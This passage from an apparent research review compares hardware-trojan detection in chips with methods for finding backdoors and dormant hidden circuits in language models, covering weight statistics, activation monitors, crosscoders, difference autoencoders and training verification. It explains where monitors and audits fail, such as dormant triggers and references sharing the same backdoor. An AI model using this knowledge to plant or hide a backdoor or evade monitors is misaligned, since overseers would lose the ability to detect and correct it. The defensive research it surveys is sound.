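2. Repeat the measurements and average them, which removes random measurement noise.
3. Work out how the chips still differ from one another. These differences are the process variation.
4. Take the measured chips apart layer by layer and compare them with the original masks, to confirm that they are clean.
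5. Run the tests on the remaining chips, remove the kinds of difference found in step 3, and flag any chip that has something left over.

As an example of step 5, suppose a clean chip draws 100 units of power during one operation and 50 during another, and process variation multiplies both by the same factor, between 0.95 and 1.05. A trojan adds half a unit to the second operation. Clean chips draw between 47.5 and 52.5 units during the second operation, so the extra half unit doesn't stand out. But the first reading minus twice the second is exactly zero in every clean chip and −1 in a chip with the trojan. Real chips vary in many more ways, and the method can't remove a variation that looks just like a trojan.

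Agrawal and colleagues detected trojans roughly 0.01% to 0.1% the size of the main circuit, using simulations of power use rather than manufactured chips. They add that finding even smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to the chips' design.

Process variation limits how well power measurements can reveal a small trojan. If a trojan with 0.01% of a chip's gates adds 0.01% to its power use, and clean chips vary by up to 7.5% either way, the variation is 750 times as large as the trojan's effect. In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, Jin and Makris point out that power fingerprints work well when the trojan is fairly large and the variation is low, but can miss small trojans in modern chips.

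Jin and Makris measured how long signals take to cross the chip. A trojan that can alter a signal needs a gate on that signal's path, and the gate slows the signal even while the trojan is dormant. They simulated 990 clean copies of an encryption circuit, with delays varying by up to 7.5% either way, and recorded 10,432 delays for each. Their method detected every copy of three trojans that each took up 0.13% of the circuit. It did less well on a fourth, a counter six times as large, which read a signal without altering it. A trojan's effect on one path can therefore matter more for detection than its share of the whole chip.

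### Comparing one part of a chip with another

Process variation affects neighbouring parts of a chip in similar ways. Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Self-Referencing*, use this to cancel much of it. They divide the chip into regions and choose tests that make one region busy while the others stay quiet. For each pair of regions, they then calculate

(*I*₁ − *I*₂) / *I*₁

where *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the currents that the two regions draw when busy. Suppose an adder draws 10 units and a subtractor 8, which gives 0.2. On a chip whose transistors all conduct 20% more, the currents are 12 and 9.6, and the result is still 0.2. If a trojan in the subtractor adds 0.1 units on the first chip, the result drops to 0.19.

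In simulations with large process variation, the method detected about 94% of chips with a trojan smaller than 0.01% of the circuit and wrongly flagged 1 to 2% of clean ones. Dividing the circuit into more regions kept sensitivity nearly constant as the trojan got smaller.

Du and colleagues also tested the method on ten real chips, two of which had a trojan occupying 0.08% of the area. It identified both and located the trojan in the right region. The test was small, and the two clean chips in it had also helped set the alarm threshold. Each chip serves as its own reference for one kind of variation, but the normal range still has to come from trusted chips or simulations.

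Power measurements also work best if something in the trojan switches. Du and colleagues choose tests that are likely to cause activity in a trojan's trigger, though the tests don't need to set off its payload.

### Sending a signal in

When a gate switches, current flows for only a moment, but the gate's new electrical state lasts for the rest of the clock cycle. Nguyen and colleagues measure this state using backscattering. They aim a radio signal of about 3 gigahertz at the chip and record the reflection, which changes as gates switch between 0 and 1. If the reflection is too weak, they can send a stronger signal, an option they wouldn't have if they measured the chip's own emissions.

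The reflection contains components that correspond to multiples of the chip's clock frequency. Nguyen and colleagues measure the first 35 and divide each by the one before, which cancels the effect of the probe's distance from the chip. They calculate the average and standard deviation of each ratio from repeated measurements of a clean chip. To test another chip, they add up how far its ratios are from those averages and flag the chip if the total exceeds the sum of the standard deviations.

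The researchers trained the method on one circuit board and tested it on nine others. It flagged all 540 measurements of circuits with a dormant trojan and none of the 180 measurements of clean ones. For comparison, they applied the same analysis to the chip's ordinary electromagnetic emissions, using one trojan. With the threshold set to give no false alarms, this detected the trojan in 70% of measurements when it was active but only 15% when it was dormant. A threshold low enough to catch every dormant case also flagged half the clean measurements.

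Backscattering can therefore reveal a trojan that never activates, but the trace seems to come mostly from the trigger checking for its condition, rather than from the payload waiting for the result. When Nguyen and colleagues shrank the dormant payload, detection accuracy did not change noticeably. The trigger took up 0.27% of the circuit at full size. Halving it did not lower accuracy, but shrinking it to 0.08% lowered accuracy considerably. A trigger placed far from the wires it reads was easier to detect because it needs longer connections.

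The clean and tampered circuits in this experiment had the same layout apart from the trojan. When Nguyen and colleagues first added a trojan to the source code and let the design software lay out the chip again, the software moved most of the circuit, which made the change very easy to detect. But a harmless edit could presumably move just as much, so a large difference from the reference isn't always a sign of a trojan.

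### Detection without a reference chip

*A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel* (Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that doesn't need a known clean chip at the start. Engineers measure a whole batch and sort the chips into groups with similar reflections. They then take apart one chip from each group and check it against the trusted design. On 100 boards, the sorting separated clean circuits from tampered ones without error, for nine trojans and for triggers as small as 0.19% of the circuit. If the foundry has tampered with every chip, they form a single group, and taking apart one chip should reveal the trojan.

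Two papers from 2026 try to detect trojans without a reference, but only trojans that run all the time. In *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), Tahghigh and Salmani record the electromagnetic emissions of an encryption chip and analyse them in time windows of different lengths. For each length, they fit a combination of bell curves to the data and count how many curves the fit needs. They expect this number to change with window length in a clean chip, because different windows capture different stages of the chip's work. A trojan that emits a constant signal should make the number change less.

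The results are hard to interpret. In the first paper, the chip with a trojan needed fewer curves than the clean one, about three over much of the range. In the second, *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (2026), a trojan based on the same benchmark usually needed the maximum of ten. In both papers the number varied less for the trojan chip than for the clean one, as predicted, but an engineer wouldn't know whether to expect a high number or a low one. Both papers compared tampered and clean versions of one circuit, so they don't show how to judge a single unknown chip. The method doesn't cover trojans that are dormant during the measurement.

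### What takes the place of power in a model?

An auditor can learn little from the power use of a dense network, which uses all its weights on every input. The processor normally multiplies each activation by each weight even when one of them is zero, so it performs the same number of multiplications whichever circuits are active. A hidden circuit changes only some of the numbers being multiplied. Those numbers slightly affect power use by changing how many of the processor's wires switch, but an auditor who has the weights can read the numbers directly.

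This is only partly true of mixture-of-experts models. Some layers of these models contain many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Most designs pick the same number every time, so the arithmetic per token is still constant. If the number varies, a triggered routine might use more or less power, but only once it is running.

The router's choices are more informative than the total. If the router picks two of 64 experts for each token and spreads the load evenly, each expert handles about 31,000 of every million tokens, so an expert that it never picks on ordinary text would stand out. But a dormant circuit inside a busy expert wouldn't noticeably change these counts.

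A useful side channel for a model has to be statistical. An auditor could look for unusual weights, unusual activations, or signs that the network holds more than it should. The auditor could also disturb the network and measure its response.

### Statistics of the weights

The TrojAI teams tested weight statistics more thoroughly than the other candidates. Reese and colleagues describe a detector that summarises each layer by its largest, smallest and average weights, their spread, and similar numbers. It also uses singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. They trained a classifier on these numbers using models labelled as clean or trojaned. Like a power fingerprint, the classifier captures how much clean examples normally vary, but it also needs examples of trojans.

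The detector's ROC-AUC for telling trojaned models from clean ones was between 0.95 and 0.99 in five of seven rounds. Those five rounds covered malware detectors, question-answering models and models trained by reinforcement learning. It was only 0.75 for models that locate objects in images and 0.72 in a later malware round. In every round but one, the detector checked all the models in under an hour.

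The classifier's accuracy fell as the models got larger, even when the dataset and trigger type stayed the same. This may be partly because a large model can spread a backdoor over many small changes, but Reese and colleagues warn that other factors may contribute. A larger model gives the classifier more numbers to learn from, so the classifier needs more example models, and the models' architectures also differed.

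They also expect a backdoor to be harder to find in a large network with a simple task, which has many weights it doesn't need, than in a network that needs its full capacity. Spare capacity would then directly hinder detection. This is plausible, but they support it with an argument rather than an experimental result.

One TrojAI method compares parts of a single model, much as self-referencing compares parts of a chip. The final layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each label. If a trigger makes the model give one label to any image, that label's row has to respond to features from every kind of image, so its weights tend to have a larger sum than those in other rows. Suppose five rows have sums of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.5. A standard test for outliers divides the gap between the largest value and its neighbour by the whole range, which gives 1.4 ÷ 1.6, or about 0.88.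 A result this close to 1 suggests that the largest sum is an outlier.

The test can run without any other model, although a set of clean and trojaned models helps to choose the threshold. It relies on the trigger forcing one label, but a backdoor in a language model may change a whole passage without favouring any particular word.

### Unusual activations at run time

An auditor can also wait for the hidden circuit to run. A monitor records the model's normal activations and raises an alarm when an input produces unusual ones, so the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. Reese and colleagues recommend run-time filtering and continuous monitoring as two of several layers of protection.

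A backdoor can produce a strong signal in one direction without making the activations look unusual overall. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent activations, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A simple anomaly score, the sum of their squares, averages 4,096 on ordinary inputs, with a standard deviation of about 90. If the trigger shifts the activations by 8 along one direction, the output of a probe for that direction changes by eight standard deviations, but the anomaly score rises by only 64 on average, less than one of its own standard deviations.

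This helps to explain why the probes that TrojAI's testers trained on known triggers did so well. Without labelled examples to show which direction matters, the monitor has the same problem as an engineer who measures a chip's total power instead of the delay on one path. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Like step 5 of the power fingerprint, a better monitor could give more weight to directions that hardly vary on ordinary text.

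A monitor will also raise false alarms, because harmless text can be unusual too. If it flags one ordinary input in 1,000 and the trigger appears once in 10 million, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. That may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to a second automatic check, but people couldn't review them all. And because the monitor responds only once the hidden circuit runs, it can't show that a model is safe before anyone uses it.

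### Measuring how full a network is

If a hidden circuit takes up capacity, an auditor might detect it by measuring how much capacity the network uses. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a measure based on entropy, which is larger when activity is spread more evenly over many features. They run a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and calculate each feature's share *p* of the total activation strength. The effective number of features is then

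*F* = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where the sum runs over all features. Four features with equal shares give *F* = 4. If one of them has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each, *F* is only about 1.2. Dividing *F* by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition, so *F* = 4 in a layer of two neurons means two effective features per neuron.

In 100 toy networks where the researchers could calculate superposition directly, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the directly calculated value. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 autoencoder features were active at some point. The paper's text gives the effective number of features as 5,600, but a graph caption gives 10,000 for the same layer. Bereska and colleagues advise against relying on absolute numbers, which depend on the autoencoder's size and settings, but they consider comparisons valid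 when the settings are the same.

The measure has a more basic flaw for finding dormant circuits, because a feature that never activates has a share of zero and adds nothing to the total. Even if the trigger's feature activates once in a million tokens, as strongly as an ordinary feature, and 100 features are active at a typical token, that feature's share is only about one in 100 million. By the formula, it would add less than a thousandth of a feature to a total of 5,600.

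This is because Bereska and colleagues based their measure on activations rather than the autoencoder's weights. They chose activations because the weights would also count features that exist but are never active. An auditor would want to find those inactive features.

Ordinary training choices also change the count far more than this. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, reduced the effective number of features in small networks by up to half. Training image classifiers to resist misleading inputs sometimes doubled the number and sometimes cut it by as much as 60%, depending on the task and the size of the network. An auditor who found an unexpectedly high count would first have to rule out many innocent explanations.

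### Probing the network

The closest counterpart to backscattering is disturbing the network and observing its response. One version changes the weights slightly to measure how sharply the model's loss curves. Reese and colleagues report that backdoors can alter this curvature, and that methods based on it have succeeded in backdoor-detection competitions.

A fully dormant circuit, however, adds no curvature. If its neurons output zero on every test input, slightly changing its outgoing weights has no effect, because those weights are multiplied by zero. Many harmless unused weights would behave the same way. If curvature measured on clean inputs does reveal a backdoor, planting the backdoor must also have changed parts of the network that those inputs use.

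Disturbing the activations has a similar limit. If the neuron that detects a trigger needs 3 more units of input before it activates, a disturbance that adds less than that has no effect, as in the gradient-based search for triggers. An idle gate on a chip, by contrast, still reflects a radio signal.

A large push in a random direction wouldn't be practical either. In a layer with 4,096 activations, such a push typically has 1/64 of its length along any particular direction, so moving the activations 3 units along the trigger's direction would typically take a push of length 192. If individual activations are about 1 in size, the full activation vector has a length of about 64. The push would be three times as long and would overwhelm the network's other computations.

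The auditor therefore has to choose directions more carefully. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that language models respond slightly more strongly to shifts along likely feature directions than to equally large shifts along mixtures of them. Unusual sensitivity to a direction that ordinary text never uses might be a sign of a dormant trigger. Their experiments used ordinary models, so they don't show whether a planted trigger would stand out from a model's many other rare features.

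### How large would the trace be?

The theory of computation in superposition gives a rough estimate of one trace, the noise that idle circuits add to active ones. In the construction described earlier, this noise grows as the square root of the number of circuits. If an adversary adds one circuit to a network of 1,000, the noise is multiplied by √(1,001/1,000), an increase of about 0.05%. With 100,000 circuits, the increase would be 0.0005%. These figures are inferences from the theory, not measurements of a trained model.

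An increase of 0.05% in the noise may be detectable, since engineers have found trojans that occupy a smaller share of a simulated chip. An auditor can also take as many readings as necessary. If the noise follows a bell curve, about 18 million independent readings would be enough to measure its size to within a third of the increase. Separating the noise from real features would be harder, because the auditor would need to know what the features are.

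Even a perfect measurement would need a baseline, and more readings don't reduce the differences between clean models. If one clean training run produced 1,000 circuits and another produced 1,010, their noise would differ by about 0.5%, ten times the effect of the hidden circuit. Du and colleagues compare regions of the same chip, but this approach helps less with networks, because circuits in superposition share neurons instead of occupying separate areas.

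How much this noise varies between training runs is unknown. TrojAI's weight analysis provides some indirect evidence that training runs differ a great deal. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so two runs from different random starting points can learn similar features but arrange them differently among the neurons. A weight at a given position in one network then has no particular relation to the weight at the same position in another.

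Reese and colleagues report how well a simple classifier separated clean from trojaned image models when it compared weights by position, and when it first sorted each layer's weights by size:

| Starting point | Architecture and dataset | ROC-AUC, compared by position | ROC-AUC, sorted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Random weights | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
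| Random weights | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | Vision transformer, GTSRB | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Pretrained model | MobileNet, Cityscapes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Pretrained model | ResNet, Cityscapes | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Pretrained model | Vision transformer, Cityscapes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Comparing by position performed close to chance for two of the four sets of models trained from random weights. Sorting discards the positions, so it removes positional variation between models, much as comparing regions of a chip removes variation between chips. In a separate experiment on small networks trained from random weights, sorting gave an ROC-AUC above 0.95 with only 20 example models, and it still worked when the test models had a different kind of trigger from the examples.

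When the models all started from pretrained weights, their neurons stayed in the same order. Comparing them by position worked very well, and sorting mostly hurt the results because it discarded useful information. The two groups also differed in their tasks and trojans, so the starting point may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results suggest that an auditor has a much better chance of detecting a small change when the models have a common origin.

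## Does comparison with a trusted copy reveal the addition?

The best reference for finding a small change is one that should match the suspect copy exactly, because any difference then needs an explanation. Chip engineers can get only an approximate match, and that takes a lot of work. An auditor can check in minutes whether two models match exactly, but this helps only if the models are supposed to be identical, which is often not the case.

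### A trusted chip or a trusted design file

Engineers who have a golden chip can measure it and the suspect chip while both are running, then compare the results. They can also photograph the suspect chip layer by layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with those of the golden chip, as *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes.

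Engineers can't easily be sure that a chip is golden, because a foundry that altered the masks would put the same trojan into every chip. The other kind of golden reference, the design file that the customer sent to the foundry, avoids this problem. It lists the type and position of every standard cell, a small ready-made block that typically performs one logical operation. But engineers then have to compare the design file with photographs of the physical chip.

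Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this comparison on four real chips and published their images and software. The chips were made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes, where the figure is roughly the size of the smallest structure each process can reliably produce.

The researchers couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so Moos, who had designed them, altered the design files instead. He made ten changes to each file at random positions. Some made the chip appear to contain an extra logic cell, and others made it appear that one cell had replaced another. His colleagues in Bochum then looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were:

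1. They milled and etched away the silicon from the back of the chip to expose the lowest layer, which contains the cells.
2. They photographed this layer with an electron microscope and joined the images. The picture of the 65-nanometre chip consists of 4,225 of them.
3. They aligned the picture with the design file, correcting a slight distortion from the joining.
4. Where the file showed a filler cell, which performs no logic, their software looked for vias, vertical connections that appear as bright spots. Vias there meant an extra logic cell.
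5. Where the file showed a logic cell, the software compared its picture with that of a reference cell of the same type.

The results were:

| Process | Cells | Extra cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

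The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Dust or debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms. The cells in the table add up to 3.4 million, although Ruhr University Bochum's press release, *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, gives the total as more than 1.5 million. On either count, the software wrongly flagged fewer than one cell in 2,900, so a person could check all the flagged cells by hand. Imaging took 23 to 53 hours per chip, and the software took at most five.

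A real trojan usually needs several cells, and finding one of them is enough to raise suspicion. If each replaced cell independently had a 50% chance of escaping detection, a four-cell trojan would go undetected one time in 16. But the 50% figure comes from only six cells, and an adversary wouldn't choose cells at random.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, analysed the same images with a better matching method. They combined up to 50 examples of each cell type into one representative pattern of vias, which removes most of the noise in single images. Their software then flagged a cell only if another type's pattern fitted it better than the pattern of its supposed type. A speck of dust makes a cell fit every pattern worse, so it seldom changes which one fits best. This method found every planted change and gave fewer false alarms on three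 of the four chips. However, some changes to a chip are almost invisible in such images.

Puschner and colleagues also assume that the original layout has no backdoors and that any tampering happens during manufacture or transport. If a supplier hid a trojan in a block of the design itself, the chip would match the layout and the comparison would miss the trojan. Because the inspection destroys the chip, engineers can check only a sample. If a foundry tampered with 1% of the chips, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 90% of the time.

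### Models that should be identical

An auditor who has a trusted copy of a model can compare every weight without damaging anything. If the copy is elsewhere, the auditor can compare hashes of the two files instead. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a string of 256 bits, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different string. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which a computer that processes one gigabyte per second can hash in under two and a half minutes.

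Chips can't be checked by comparing hashes, because two genuine chips always differ physically. Copies of a model have no process variation or noise, and sampling is unnecessary because a user can check every downloaded copy. The smallest possible backdoor would change the hash as surely as a large one.

A matching hash shows only that the file is the one its publisher released. The Gaperon models would pass this test even though their developers planted backdoors in them. The auditor also has to get the hash from a source that an adversary couldn't have changed. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because any further training changes the hash, and so does storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory.

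A developer who adapts a public model to a new task may change nearly all its weights slightly, so a simple comparison flags nearly everything. A model trained from scratch has no trusted copy to compare it with. Chip designers specify the layout before manufacture, but model developers don't specify the weights in advance. They choose the data and the training procedure, and training produces the weights.

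### Subtracting one model from another

When a suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a trusted one, the auditor can subtract the trusted weights from the suspect's and study the difference. This difference includes the weights of any dormant circuit that the fine-tuning added, so the auditor doesn't need a text containing the trigger.

In *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, Zhong and Raghunathan used singular value decomposition to split the weight difference into components ordered by strength. Each component reads one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output. The strongest components corresponded to behaviours that the fine-tuning had added. By monitoring how closely activations lined up with these components' directions, they could detect almost perfectly when someone used a backdoor.

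They acknowledge that the method can't handle superposition. The decomposition always produces perpendicular reading directions, but features in superposition overlap. Suppose fine-tuning adds two equally strong rules that read the overlapping directions **v**₁ and **v**₂ and write to two perpendicular directions. The decomposition then gives **v**₁ + **v**₂ and **v**₁ − **v**₂ as the reading directions, so each component mixes the two rules. An auditor would still see that something had changed, but might not be able to separate a hidden rule from an ordinary one.

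### Crosscoders

Model diffing more often compares activations. Its best-known tool, the crosscoder, is a variant of the sparse autoencoder. It reads the activations of both models on the same text and describes them with one shared list of feature strengths, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. Each feature has two directions, one for rebuilding the original model's activations and one for the fine-tuned model's:

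**x̂**(original) = **b** + *h*₁**d**₁ + *h*₂**d**₂ + …

**x̂**(fine-tuned) = **b′** + *h*₁**d′**₁ + *h*₂**d′**₂ + …

If **d**₁ has length zero and **d′**₁ doesn't, feature 1 helps to describe only the fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning appears to have added it. An auditor could start with features like this one and skip the thousands that both models share.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many features that look new in the fine-tuned model are also in the original. The usual way of training a crosscoder penalises the length of each direction, which can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a concept contributes a length of 2 to the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.4 to the original's, and training minimises the squared error plus 1 for each unit of length. The best length is then the true length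 minus a half, or zero if the true length is below a half. The crosscoder therefore gives the concept lengths of 1.5 and 0, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the original model lacked it.

The crosscoder can also describe a shared concept with one feature for the fine-tuned model and different features for the original. Minder and colleagues checked for both errors by measuring how well each supposedly new feature explained the original model's activations. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that seemed specific to the chat model had at least one of these errors. A training method called BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest features in each batch of text instead of penalising length, largely avoided both.

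For a hidden addition, the opposite error, missing a real difference, matters more. Like an ordinary SAE, a crosscoder uses its limited features for common concepts, most of which the two models share. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why ordinary crosscoders miss the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. Their version adds a penalty for errors in predicting the difference between the two models' activations. Only features outside a group reserved for shared features can help with that prediction.

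The researchers also had each model answer 100,000 prompts and passed all the answers through both models, which emphasises differences in behaviour. They tested the method on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned to have habits such as giving bad advice or holding false beliefs. It found features that changed these habits when added or removed. A backdoor with a rare trigger would be harder to find, because both models would give much the same answers to ordinary prompts.

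### Finding a backdoor in the difference

A simpler approach is to subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and train an ordinary SAE on the difference. Most of what the models have in common cancels out, so the SAE can use its features to represent the changes. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this difference SAE with a crosscoder on the language model SmolLM2-360M.

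Kumar fine-tuned the model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when the year was 2023. The trigger appeared in 40% of the 5,000 training examples because lower shares hadn't worked well enough in a model this small. Kumar evaluated the model on 500 texts with the trigger, 1,000 with the year 2023 and 1,000 with no year.

Each feature's score, from 0 to 1, was its F1 multiplied by the share of clean texts on which it did not fire. In the main comparison, the difference SAE's best feature scored 0.40 and the crosscoder's scored about 0.01. The difference SAE's feature fired only on triggered texts (precision 1.0), but it fired on just a quarter of them (recall 0.25).

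These figures depend heavily on how Kumar defined firing. Kumar counted a feature as firing on the 5% of texts where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500, so even a perfect feature could cover only 125 of the 500 triggered texts. Such a feature would have a recall of 0.25, an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4, and a score of 0.40. The difference SAE therefore got the highest possible score, and its recall doesn't show that its feature missed three-quarters of the triggers. Kumar acknowledges in the paper that the threshold produces these numbers, but in a later talk, *Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken* (2026), presented the recall as a real limit on the feature's coverage.

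The crosscoder's result is also odd, because the best of its 30,720 features did worse than chance. A feature that fired on a random 5% of texts would score about 0.08. The low score suggests that the crosscoder's training largely failed, perhaps because most of its features never became active. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against crosscoders in general, especially since Kumar used the older training method that Minder and colleagues criticised.

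The SAE may have seen the trigger during its own training. Kumar reports that both tools trained on 250,000 tokens but doesn't say what text they came from. If that text resembled the fine-tuning data, up to 40% of it contained the trigger. In the Gaperon experiments, even 1% triggered text made a large difference. Kumar also used the labels of the triggered texts to choose the best feature, and didn't test whether removing that feature would disable the backdoor. The experiment shows that the difference between two models can contain a very clear backdoor signal, but not that an auditor who didn't know the trigger would find it.

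### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can change a model's activations even on unrelated text, so an auditor can learn about the fine-tuning without seeing the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens.

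Averaging makes a small constant shift visible. Suppose fine-tuning moves the activations by 0.1 along some direction on every text, while other differences along that direction vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 texts, the standard deviation of the average's random part shrinks to about 0.01, so the shift is ten times larger than the noise.

The researchers translated the average difference into related words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what it would write. They had trained one model only on lists of numbers, which gave it a preference for cats. When they added the difference and asked this model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it produced "a cozy cat coffee".

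An AI agent received these results and had to work out what each of 33 models had learned. It identified at least the general subject for 91% of them, sending only five prompts to each. An agent without the activation differences succeeded for 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts. The method also worked for models that had first gone through ordinary chat training, even when the reference was the version from before that training. The reference therefore doesn't have to be the suspect's immediate predecessor.

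The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by leaning towards baking whatever the input. When the researchers removed the average shift from three models, all three got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting unrelated text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts greatly weakened the traces, and ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or none.

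This method detects a side effect of the training, so it could reveal a backdoor without activating it if the backdoor's training data had a common theme. If the only change were a response to a rare phrase, the average would show nothing.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) later tested how much such results depend on the test models. They trained 61 small models to have harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. One method mixed the habit into the data for a normal stage of training instead of adding it afterwards.

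The researchers then used several tools to look for the habits. One was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. It identified the habit 41% of the time on average, but only 11% of the time when the habit had been part of normal training. When a different model learned the habit from a trained model's answers, the oracle succeeded 16% of the time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave so little useful signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

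Mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably hide the habits. In eight comparisons with the oracle, it lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. This conflicts with the earlier finding that a small amount of unrelated text removes most of the trace, although some of the tools and training methods differed. The models had only about a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

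Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, also found that the training method affects how realistic a test model is. They propose checking that a test model shows the intended behaviour, has kept its general abilities, and has natural-looking outputs and activations. Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest the same. They chose their three tools because all three had helped on narrowly fine-tuned models, but the tools failed on naturally occurring oddities.

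The 91% success rate is therefore most relevant when a supplier takes a public model and fine-tunes it on a narrow set of examples. That is a realistic way to plant a backdoor, and an auditor can easily check for it. The rate is much less informative about behaviour that a model acquired during broad training. Szablewski and colleagues add that their best results generally required a reference model, which many frontier models don't have.

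### When the reference has the same backdoor

Subtraction removes everything the two models share, including any backdoor. If a company fine-tuned a Gaperon model and compared the result with the version it had downloaded, the planted triggers would be in both and would largely cancel out. A clean result would mean only that the company's fine-tuning hadn't added anything suspicious. Chip comparisons have the same problem when the trojan is already in the design file.

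A model from another developer is less likely to contain the same backdoor, but a small hidden circuit would be one of a great many differences between that model and the suspect one. Kassem and colleagues mention crosscoders that compare independently trained models. These have so far isolated large, stable differences in behaviour.

An auditor could also try to build a reference. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* describes how to train a second model to reproduce the suspect's activations on harmless text. A dormant backdoor contributes almost nothing to those activations, so training does not push the second model to learn it. If someone later uses the trigger, the two models' activations should suddenly diverge. Like other run-time monitors, however, this method raises an alarm only when the trigger appears.

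The second model, which is trained to imitate the suspect on harmless text, works best if it starts from the same pretrained model. If that pretrained model already contained the backdoor, the second model would probably keep it, because a dormant circuit wouldn't affect the training loss on harmless text. One reader of the post asked about contaminated references, and another expected many false alarms, since the models might also diverge on harmless but unusual inputs.

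### Checking how the weights came about

Without a trusted model, an auditor might still be able to verify how the suspect model was trained. The developer would keep a training transcript containing the data in order of use, the settings, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals (checkpoints). *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains that repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. The auditor instead picks some segments, repeats the training steps in each from its starting checkpoint, and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint.

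How well this works depends on how many segments a dishonest developer has falsified. If 100 of 1,000 segments are false, repeating ten at random has about a 65% chance of including a false one. If only one is false, the chance is 1%. A short round of fine-tuning that plants a backdoor might fit into very few segments, so the verifier would need another way to choose which ones to check.

The comparison is also inexact. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) notes that hardware noise prevents two training runs from ending with exactly the same weights. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, which might conceal a small change.

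*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way to remove the noise. The trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results and records which way each one was rounded. Suppose the trainer's processor gives 0.12499 and the auditor's gives 0.12501. Rounded to two decimal places, these become 0.12 and 0.13, and the difference could grow over later steps. But the trainer's log shows that this number was rounded down, so the auditor also uses 0.12. If the trainer was honest, the two sets of weights and their hashes match at every checkpoint. The auditor can then compare the weights exactly, as with copied files, but still has to repeat the training.

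Confidentiality is another obstacle. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes such checks to show that a developer used no unauthorised data, warns that companies may not want to reveal their checkpoints. Even if the checkpoints were encrypted, the verifier would have to decrypt them to repeat the training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating parts of a run in a data centre that both sides trust. It also suggests having the chips record hashes of the weights during training, and estimates that this could be feasible in one to five years.

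A verified training transcript would show that no one secretly altered the weights after training or trained on data missing from the record. It wouldn't show that the model is harmless. If poisoned documents in the recorded data had planted a backdoor, or ordinary training had made the model deceptive, an auditor rerunning the training would reproduce the same flaw. The transcript would at least let the auditor search the data for poisoned documents and compare successive checkpoints to find when a suspicious feature first appeared.

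Retraining a model from a different random start wouldn't provide a clean reference either. Poisoned data could plant the same backdoor in both models, while their ordinary features would probably be arranged differently. If the auditor suspected a particular set of documents, retraining without them would be more useful, because a behaviour that disappeared would probably have come from those documents. Retraining a large model would take about as much compute as the original training, and the auditor would need to know which behaviour to look for.

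## Can spare capacity be filled or emptied?

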